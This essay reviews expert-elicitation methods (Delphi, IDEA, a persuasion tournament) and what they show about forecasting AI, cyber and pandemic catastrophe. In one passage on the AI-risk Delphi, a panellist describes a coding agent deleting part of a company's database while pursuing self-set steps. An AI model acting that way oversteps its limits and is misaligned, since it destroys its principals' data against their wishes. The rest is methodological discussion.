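Its members were also the least inclined to change their forecasts. When they did, they tended to move towards the truth, whereas the other two panels made larger changes that showed no such tendency. Rowe and Wright conclude that information moves people less than group pressure does, but in a better direction. In 1974, Best had similarly found that panels that saw reasons as well as averages judged more accurately than panels that saw only averages.

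This makes convergence a particularly poor measure of success for Delphi. An organiser who wanted the camps in the AI dispute to agree could circulate medians and might well see the spread shrink, but circulating arguments instead might produce better forecasts with less movement.

The experiment does not show that sharing reasons will work when people have already heard them. Laboratory panellists usually hear each other's arguments for the first time, while people who have argued about AI risk for years can often recite the other side's case. Sharing reasons may help more on a broad panel, where a specialist in privacy or labour markets may never have read a detailed argument about loss of control.

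There is little evidence on how many rounds to hold. In one study, estimates improved up to the fourth round but not after it. In another, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright judge that three rounds are generally enough, partly because some panellists leave after each one. The average should improve if the least accurate panellists leave, but those who leave may instead be the busiest or most impatient.

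### Biological threats

Biosecurity experts, like people who study AI catastrophe, have few past cases to count. They must also judge what hostile people might do with knowledge that is still developing. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued that weighing the security risks of biological research requires first judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse. They called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty". Their panel of experts remained divided after the second round.

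That outcome is a better guide to the AI dispute than an experiment with almanac questions, because the experts were judging a threat in their own field. It doesn't prove that the procedure failed. If the evidence supports very different estimates, it is more honest for a panel to report its disagreement than to settle on a median, though a policymaker who wanted a single figure would still have to decide which experts to believe.

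*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* used a modified Delphi to ask American biosecurity experts what should be done about laboratory research that helps governments prepare for biological attack but could itself lead to an escape or misuse. The experts were asked which principles and safeguards would bring the most benefit from such work. People who disagree about the probability of an attack may be able to agree on a safeguard, since a precaution can be worth taking whether that probability is 1% or 20%, but such agreement is not evidence that their views are accurate.

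Recruiting by referral could draw a panel mostly from one side of a field with two camps, because people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 Delphi with biosafety and biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, aimed for a panel of 8 to 20 people and asked participants to refer others, partly because so many people drop out of Delphi studies.

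### The Delphi of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied Delphi directly to AI risk, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Some came from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and others came through colleagues' nominations, a public self-nomination form or the researchers' own networks. Each needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

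The panel was varied by profession but may not represent the range of opinion about AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company. The experts also rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Those who rated a risk may have specialised in it because it worried them.

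The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were and who was responsible for acting.

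Their definition of catastrophe was much broader than human extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable but less tangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy or privacy. One expert pointed out that the financial threshold could be met in a world that was doing well, for example if a million software engineers who had each earned $100,000 a year were out of work for a year. Another thought that AI-assisted scams, at over $20 billion a year, were already catastrophic.

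Using that definition, the experts' final estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both averages fell to about 12%, and five risks remained above 10%. These figures are not comparable with the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

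#### What changed between rounds

Saeri and colleagues asked a large panel for its views on AI risk, showed the panelists the views of others and had them answer again. The published results give only the final estimates. They don't show how far the estimates moved between the first round and the last, or whether their spread shrank, so the effect of the exchange is unknown. The data are public, and another researcher could work this out.

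Neither the paper's intervals nor its consensus figures show whether the experts moved closer together between rounds. The average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, which expresses uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts could be much further apart. The paper defines consensus as at least 90% of answers lying within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% on the median itself. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They may have agreed about the extreme cases from the start, so consensus at the end is evidence of convergence only if the first round showed less of it.

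The researchers set no consensus threshold for the severity of harm. They found that after three rounds, experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe, the question that divides the camps. Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The researchers describe these as "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves" and suggest trying adversarial collaboration next.

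The experts' written comments show that some changed their answers and others considered the opposing view but kept theirs. One expert raised several ratings after reading comments that traced severe harms back to competition between AI developers. Another changed the rating for education's vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly". A third refused to follow the majority in holding regulators responsible for fraud, arguing that this was like holding judges responsible for crime. One expert kept a second-round judgement that environmental harm would stay limited in well-run companies, while another named it among the top risks.

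In at least one case, the feedback led a panellist to answer experts who held a different view of AI itself. Panellists read in an AI-generated summary of the comments on misalignment that some experts thought AI had no real goals of its own. One panellist replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through steps it has set itself. The company did not want that, and in this panellist's view it makes little difference whether the agent's aim is called a "goal". Delphi's designers hoped for this kind of exchange, but the published excerpts do not include any reply from the sceptics. The comments also can't be used to count how many panellists changed their minds, because the researchers selected them to illustrate different lines of reasoning.

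#### Learning, conformity and drop-out

Even a full set of before-and-after figures would not show why people changed their estimates. Every panellist received the same kind of feedback, with charts of the panel's answers alongside its comments, and there was no control group. Someone who changed an estimate might have been persuaded by an argument, noticed that their answer was far from most others, thought of something new on their own, or read the news, since AI can change a lot in three months.

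Another feature of the design worked in the opposite direction. To save effort, the researchers filled in each expert's previous answers at the start of the next round. Panellists could leave these as they were, so an unchanged answer might reflect a considered view or just a lack of time. The supplement's example of feedback on severity is for the third round only, while its example for vulnerability is for the second and third. The experts may therefore have had fewer chances to revise their severity estimates than the phrase "three-round Delphi" suggests.

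Drop-out between rounds can look like a change of mind. Suppose the 58 people who did not finish had put the chance of some catastrophe at 30% on average, and the 214 who stayed had put it at 19%. The average would fall from about 21% to 19% after the 58 left, even if nobody revised their answer. If the people who left held the most extreme views, the spread would shrink as well. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing only the answers of people who took part in both rounds, but still won't know how the people who left would have responded to the feedback.

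A future organiser could distinguish learning from conformity by randomly dividing a panel of this size into three groups. Before answering again, the first group would get no feedback, the second would see only the distribution of answers, and the third would see only the reasons. This would repeat Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment with real experts and a question they care about. With 272 people, each group would have about 90, far more than a typical Delphi panel. The organiser would need to ask everyone about the same few risks, though, because a group of 34 raters is too small to divide three ways.

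### Anonymity when the camps are public

Hiding names works less well when answers reveal which side their authors are on, as they often do in the AI dispute. Saeri and colleagues published an anonymous comment that cites "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons" for a concern about misalignment. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are among the best-known writers to argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, so anyone who knows the field can tell which side the commenter is on. An estimate alone may be just as revealing, since someone who gives a 25% chance of extinction is unlikely to be a sceptic.

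Panellists who recognise which camp an argument comes from can discount it without knowing who made it. They may also recognise a famous argument and treat it with the respect or hostility they feel towards the person who made it famous. Anonymity therefore removes less bias from a panel on AI risk than from one estimating, say, the number of bombs needed to destroy an industry, where few people have a public position to defend.

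Anonymity can still protect the person who answers. Someone who has told interviewers that the risk is 20%, or who works for a company that plays the risk down, may have something to lose by announcing a different figure, but can give it privately. Saeri and colleagues show that this is possible even when a panel's membership is public. They list many of their panellists as co-authors but published the comments without linking them to individuals. For people with reputations at stake, this protection is probably the strongest reason to use Delphi on AI risk, and it requires only that they trust the organiser.

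The case for repeated numerical feedback is much weaker. It depends on less-informed people moving towards better-informed ones, and nobody can say which camp is better informed about a catastrophe that has never happened. An average across two camps may also match almost nobody's opinion. Panellists could at least see what they disagree about if they were shown a chart of both camps' answers, with the reasons each camp gave.

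An organiser could test how anonymous the comments are by asking panellists to guess which camp wrote each one. If they guess correctly nearly every time, the facilitator could rewrite the comments in neutral language, without familiar names and slogans, and ask again. If panellists can still identify the camp behind a comment, they are recognising the argument itself, and hiding the author's name will do little to make them judge it more fairly.

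## Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol puts a discussion between panellists' first and second private estimates, so they can ask each other what an unclear comment meant, which Delphi panellists have no way to do. Because rank and self-assurance can again influence the estimates once panellists talk, the facilitator keeps the discussion to a narrow purpose.

### The four-step question

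Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, give the full wording of the question that experts answer in each round. The Australian Department of Defence was considering an aircraft, which the researchers call the "Skua", that its forces had never flown. For each possible cause of accidents, such as weather or inexperienced crews, the experts had to suppose that a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size lost a certain number of Skuas. They then answered four questions:

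1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number that Australia would lose for this reason?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

The first two questions make experts think about how the answer could turn out low or high before they settle on a best estimate. The fourth question addresses overconfidence. People asked for a range at a fixed confidence, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. According to Hemming and colleagues, a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own range and then said how sure of it they were.

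One expert may then be 60% sure of a range and another 95% sure, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common confidence before drawing the graph:

rescaled lowest = best − (best − lowest) × (common confidence / stated confidence)

rescaled highest = best + (highest − best) × (common confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose three experts each give a lowest value of 6, a best estimate of 10 and a highest value of 20, and the common confidence is 80%.

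| Stated confidence | Multiplier | Rescaled range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.6 to 26 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 6 to 20 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 6.8 to 18 |

If the first expert's lowest value had been 2, the rescaled figure would be −2.8, and the analyst would set it to zero if the quantity cannot be negative. This linear stretching is crude, but its main purpose is to let panellists compare their ranges during the discussion. Anyone who thinks the new range misrepresents them can correct it in the second round. Some of the defence experts needed to, because they had thought in whole aircraft and their ranges often became too wide to be useful when the analysts stretched them from 60% to 90% confidence.

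Linear rescaling works badly for very small probabilities. A sceptic might give a best guess of 0.1% for an AI catastrophe, with limits of 0.01% and 1% and 50% confidence in that range. Rescaling to 80% confidence gives an upper limit of 1.54% and a lower limit below zero. The same calculation in log odds gives limits of about 0.0025% and 3.9%, which is probably closer to what the sceptic means.

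### What the facilitator does

In the Great Barrier Reef study, each group received graphs of its first estimates, with members' comments, and then had ten days to discuss them by email. Members sent their remarks to the facilitator, who circulated them once a day.

One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow behind a boat at Rib Reef. The facilitator asked to hear from people at the low and high ends of the range. One participant changed an estimate of 60 to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was near Innisfail, realised that it was closer to Townsville, and lowered their estimate to 4. A third pointed out that the previous year's count was 0.05 and doubted that it would rise more than tenfold. The surveyors eventually counted 0.14 per tow.

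The first of these people corrected a slip, the second corrected a fact, and the third supplied a figure that others may not have looked up. None of them had to give up a theory about starfish. Hemming and colleagues had also asked the agencies that collect the data to check the questions for clarity, but two of the fourteen were still ambiguous and drew widely scattered answers. The defence facilitators found one question with two equally valid readings and split it.

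Facilitators also press for counter-arguments. In the defence workshops, they showed each graph on a screen and asked the experts to consider the full range of opinion and the reasons behind it, while a second facilitator took notes. The experts identified more than 207 factors that could raise or lower aircraft losses. The facilitators thought people talked more and gave fuller reasons face to face than by email, but strong personalities were harder to manage.

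Protocols that place discussion between two private estimates do not call for agreement, whereas the bodies that assess endangered species and climate change both advise their experts to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues object that this advice includes little guidance on how to reach consensus and may have led people to assume, wrongly, that consensus is the purpose of asking a group.

### The Great Barrier Reef trial

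Of 305 people invited, 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. Most of those who left said they had too many other commitments. The groups started with nine or ten members and ended with five to nine. Hemming and colleagues could not score one of the 14 questions because the agency that counted stranded turtles changed its methods during the study.

To score accuracy, they placed each question's answers on a scale from the lowest best estimate anyone gave to the highest, then measured the ratio between each estimate and the truth. Zero is a perfect score, and the worst possible is about 0.3. Calibration is again the share of 80% ranges that contained the truth. To score informativeness, they divided the width of each range by the full spread of answers, so a lower score means a narrower range.

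| Measure | Median individual, before | Median individual, after | Median group, before | Median group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of best estimate | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| 80% ranges containing the truth | 69% | Rose for 25 people, fell for 8 | 69% | 77% |
| Relative width of range | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After the discussion, the ranges contained the truth more often without being wider, so panellists must have shifted them towards the true values. Accuracy also improved, although the typical panellist changed only three best estimates out of thirteen, and seven ranges. Of the 44 people who changed any best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less accurate. About two-thirds of individual changes were improvements.

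The benefit to the groups was smaller and less consistent. When a group's average moved, it moved towards the truth only 52% of the time. Usually only one or two members had changed their answer to a given question, so the average hardly shifted. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink and thought that people held on to their first estimates too firmly. Members of the AI camps have more reason to hold on to theirs than these participants, who had no public position on starfish to defend.

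News also interfered. During the discussion, newspapers began to report coral bleaching almost daily, and participants raised their estimates of how many reefs would show it, even though the reports were mostly about the warmer north and the question concerned cooler reefs in the south. A panel on AI would have this problem nearly every week.

### Separating discussion from averaging

IDEA reduces error through averaging and through a second round of estimates after discussion. An organiser deciding whether to pay for a discussion needs to know how much each contributes. In the reef study, the error fell from 0.042 for the median individual before discussion to 0.027 for the median group after it. Averaging accounts for 0.011 of that fall if it is counted first, which leaves 0.004 for the second round. If the second round is counted first, it accounts for 0.007 and averaging for 0.008. The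 shares depend on the order because the two steps partly correct the same mistakes. If someone types 60 instead of 0.6, for example, averaging with the rest of the group dilutes the mistake, and discussion removes it.

By this rough estimate, the second round produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement in accuracy. Some of that may come just from people thinking again, although in Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, the students who answered twice without discussion did not improve.

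Averaging had an even larger effect in the defence study. Hemming and colleagues invited 113 people, of whom 23 agreed and 20 completed both rounds, including a two-day workshop. They added 14 calibration questions to measure performance. Eleven of the 20 experts had seen or already knew some of the answers, partly because the questionnaire contained links they were supposed to ignore, so the researchers based the scores on the other nine, all men.

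Before discussion, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth for only 5 of the 14 questions, while the average of all nine experts' ranges contained it for 13. Discussion helped eight of the nine experts, whose ranges then contained a median of 2.5 more answers, and it brought the best estimates of seven closer to the truth. Six of the nine still failed the study's statistical test of calibration. Discussion barely improved the group average, which still contained 13 answers and whose error fell only from 0.08 to 0.07.

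Averaging corrected overconfidence in the defence study but not in the reef study, most likely because the analysts averaged in different ways. Suppose one expert gives a range of 10 to 20 and another gives 40 to 50. The reef analysts averaged the limits, which would give 25 to 35, a range as narrow as either expert's. The defence analysts pooled the experts' whole probability distributions, which would give roughly 10 to 50. The pooled range is wide because the experts disagree, and its width makes it likely to contain the truth. If a forceful discussion had brought all nine defence experts to one narrow range, the panel would have lost the disagreement that made pooling valuable.

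Both studies asked mainly about quantities. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial closest in form to the AI question, in which participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events. Their combined forecasts performed well compared with a simple average of probabilities and with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Hanea and colleagues credit the discussion with removing arbitrary differences in how participants read the questions and with letting them share and debate what they knew. They also warn that some results were not statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect important effects. The trial gives limited support for using IDEA to estimate probabilities, and only for events whose outcomes can be checked soon.

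### Whether status predicts performance

Burgman and colleagues tested in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) whether an organiser could save effort by asking only the most eminent people. Hemming and colleagues cite the work as evidence that experience, qualifications and reputation do not reliably identify good judges. A single person sometimes beats the group, but an organiser can rarely tell in advance who that will be.

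The reef study had similar results. Hemming and colleagues compared the 76 first-round participants by age, nationality, title, employer and whether anyone had previously asked them for expert advice on the reef. None of these made a clear difference to accuracy, calibration or informativeness. People who rated themselves highly on a subject were not significantly more accurate about it. Participants had also nominated colleagues, some as experts and others as non-experts who might have some insight. Thirteen of the nominated experts and six of the nominated non-experts took part. The nominated experts may have been slightly more accurate, but the groups overlapped too much to be sure, and the best performers were people nobody had nominated.

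The only clear difference was by gender. Women's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Yet participants had named 85 men as experts and only 37 women. The researchers did not know what proportion of the field were women, so they could not say whether the nominations were biased. The defence study likewise found no link between performance and years of experience or self-rating, though with nine experts it could have detected only a very strong link.

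Knowledge can still be useful, despite these results. Everyone in the reef study knew enough to understand the questions, and the panellists in Jolson and Rossow's Delphi experiment did worse outside their own fields. But among people who can follow the question, a long list of publications is a poor reason to trust one person's number over another's. For AI, this weakens both the claim that specialists must be right because they work on the subject and the case for quoting whichever famous researcher gives the most striking figure. It does not favour the superforecasters either, because their record comes from answering other kinds of question.

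### Panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, which works on measuring AI risk, have applied IDEA to a narrower question about AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without such help, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

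Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, nine took part and two of those had to leave halfway through. The researchers divided them into two groups to separate colleagues from the same organisation. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five minutes to talk and two and a half minutes to revise. The table is based on the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published, which cover seven people for the two easiest tasks and five for the rest.

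| Fastest human time for hardest task solved | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Gap between group means, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35%, then 28–29% | 25–75%, then 25.5–30% | 11.8, then 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 35–55%, then 35–45% | 25.1–30%, then 27–28% | 15.6, then 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50%, then 32–45% | 30%, then 30% | 10.0, then 9.0 |
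| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60%, then 55–60% | 32–35%, then 33% | 18.2, then 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75%, then 70–75% | 37–38%, then 38% | 32.5, then 33.7 |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, or left them in agreement, on every task. On the first task it also closed the gap between the groups, mainly because one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. The researchers report that some experts had read the question differently in the early tasks, so the discussion probably cleared up another ambiguity. On the two hardest tasks, the members of each group moved closer together while the groups moved further apart.

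By then the groups had settled on different reasons. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard hacking exercises would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that the exercises are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a language model well for this. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether a task resembled a real network and less on its difficulty. A similar person in Group A might have come to the opposite conclusion.

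Five people are too few to show that the discussions caused the split. The groups already differed by about 16 points when they first looked at the second task, so the difference may have come from which experts were in each group. The "before" figures for later tasks are also not fully independent, since the experts had already heard each other discuss the earlier ones. Even so, an organiser who had run only Group A would have reported close agreement on about 72% for the hardest task, whereas running only Group B would have shown even closer agreement on 38%.

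The experts also asked questions that the organisers had not settled: how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or only once. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the researchers answered the last question by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. They also added practice questions and had superforecasters probe the experts' reasons during the discussion.

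They also broke the attack into more steps, each easier to estimate than the whole. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this can create a new ambiguity. Each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a narrow step, so the combined figure may not describe an attack that any of them had in mind.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the fuller method with nine of the 43 experts approached. They considered a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The attack had ten components, and each expert estimated every component at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 best estimates. The experts then did a second round after an online workshop. The researchers estimated that one scenario took up to a month of part-time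 work, and they used simulated experts for the other eight.

Murray and colleagues report how the experts on the human panel differed, but not how far the workshop moved them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which may partly explain the difference. They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they took others' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts showed this pattern much more strongly than others.

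A summary of the workshop shows the kinds of disagreement that came up. Someone pointed out that one ransomware gang had required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners, so technical skill was not the main obstacle to joining. An expert who did not know this could quickly learn it and adjust their estimate. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is excellent at coding would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought that these abilities used to improve together but that newer training methods had weakened the link. No one on the panel could look up how far one ability is evidence of the other.

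### How much of the AI dispute discussion could repair

Discussion helps most when people have misread the question or have facts they haven't shared, and both happen in the dispute over AI risk. When heads of AI companies give probabilities in interviews, each answers the question as they understood it. They may differ on whether it covers only extinction or any global disaster, and on whether to assume that governments will step in. Two people who say 10% and 1% may not disagree at all if they are describing different events. A facilitator could clear up much of this confusion in an afternoon.

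Ambiguity, however, cannot explain much of the distance between the committed camps. Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned and sceptical participants about the same event by the same date, and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of 250. Unshared arguments cannot explain much of it either, since those participants could summarise each other's case well. Such arguments may matter more among AI experts at large, because Field found that their exposure to the main ideas in AI safety varies. If a panel included specialists who had never encountered these ideas, its estimates might well shift after a discussion, in either direction.

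The remaining disagreement looks like the split between Group A and Group B, which had read the same task description but disagreed about what success at the task would mean outside the exercise. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, more than from a lack of measurements. Going from the results of a hacking exercise to a prediction about working malware is a small inference compared with going from the behaviour of today's systems to a prediction about whether humanity will survive to 2100. The reef panel could also use last year's starfish count, and the ransomware panel could use records of past attacks. Murray and colleagues note that there is no baseline without AI for scenarios in which people lose control of it.

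I therefore expect an IDEA panel to improve forecasts about particular near-term harms and clarify the question about catastrophe, but not to bring the two camps much closer on the answer. Direct discussion between the camps might still narrow the gap, a possibility the malware workshop did not test because it kept the two groups apart while they estimated. Group A did not have to answer Group B's objection that real attacks are messier than exercises, and Group B did not have to explain why a model that could do in minutes what takes skilled people hours would make so little difference.

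## Arguing across camps with rewards for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, made people who disagreed about catastrophe answer each other directly. The organisers put domain experts and superforecasters on the same teams and paid those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead both groups to the same good forecasts. After four months of argument, the two groups' forecasts were still far apart.

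### Who took part and what they did

The tournament (XPT) had 169 participants. Published accounts differ on whether they were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. He also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey at the start, so there cannot have been only 80.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the recruitment and design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants checked their backgrounds. Karger calls those selected a convenience sample, since they were people willing to spend four months on forecasts. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader quoted the full report's finding that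 about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom work on catastrophic risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made private forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
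3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage. Each team also wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median, the case for higher and lower figures, and its main disagreements. In total, they wrote more than five million words.

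The first two stages resemble IDEA, and the third added what the malware workshop lacked. But by then participants had spent weeks among people like themselves, and one later wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups more stubborn.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They calculated these with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score if they report what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q can expect a score of:

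p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the person reports, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

This does not work for 2100, because few people will take more care today for a bonus that arrives in 78 years. A few months before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments were badly suited to existential risk. They proposed reciprocal prediction instead. On each long-range question, participants gave their own estimate, which was unpaid, and then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. The organisers paid them according to how close these two predictions were to the groups' actual answers. A superforecaster who thought the risk was 0.3% could say so without losing money, but had a financial reason to work out what the experts would say.

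Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers later became known. One group of 500 received no payment for accuracy, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

That result depends on choosing a target group with good judgement. Karger gives the example of predicting what a random passer-by in New York would say about a complicated subject. The best strategy might be to answer 50%, which reveals nothing about the forecaster's own view. Experts and superforecasters can be mistaken too. The main published figures for 2100 are the unpaid estimates.

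Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Good judges may see less danger, or the pattern may arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Anyone with a low estimate who made this assumption would predict the superforecasters' low estimates well. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting each other because many had worked together for years, but they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

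### How far the estimates moved

The table gives the final medians for events by 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the last two rows, which combine experts from all fields.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
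| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% probability, about twice what they gave one caused by AI. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, to extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Those causes have a geological record that forecasters can consult.

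Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 show the clearest movement. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only 18% in log odds. Karger also thinks the choice of scale matters here, and told Rodriguez and Harris that there "wasn't that much convergence".

Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts. If the experts' arguments had any effect on them, it was not enough to raise their median. The experts could have been responding to the superforecasters' arguments or to news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The superforecasters' odds fell by about a quarter, and if reassuring news had lowered the experts' odds by as much, the experts' median would have fallen from 6% to about 4.6%. The rest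 of the fall, to 3%, would need another explanation.

Drop-out may be part of the explanation. The same discussion of the institute's announcement puts drop-out at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger suspects that most of those who left would not have changed their minds much. The fall in the experts' median is statistically significant by a conventional test, but the test treats every forecast as independent, even though teammates had been reading the same arguments for weeks.

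Karger and colleagues also saw some convergence in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 and of extinction from any cause, but large gaps remained there too. They concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views, and the institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

### Biological questions without written arguments

The organisers asked the gravest biological questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons and no discussion. They feared that participants who explained how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, might give someone a dangerous idea. The two surveys give a rough idea of how much estimates change when people do not argue about the question itself.

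Williams reports that both groups' estimates of extinction from a natural pathogen fell by a factor of roughly ten. For an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters' estimate fell by about the same factor while the experts' rose slightly, which left the widest ratio in the table. Estimates of catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. These patterns hold when Williams counts only the people who answered both surveys, although just seven biological experts completed the second one.

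The survey respondents were not a proper control group, because they spent the months in between arguing about AI, nuclear weapons and milder biological events. Even so, if estimates of very small probabilities can fall to a tenth of their former size without any debate on the question, it is hard to give a long debate much credit for the fall by half in the estimates on AI.

Participants did discuss the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the groups ended much closer together on this question. The experts' median was 10.25% for engineered pathogens and 8.14% for natural ones, compared with 4% and 3.63% for the superforecasters. But this question is easier to ground in history. Teams often started from past epidemics, which implied a chance of about 20–24% by 2100 for natural pathogens, and then adjusted it downwards for vaccines, antibiotics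 and better public health. They could disagree about which centuries to count and still argue about the same list of events.

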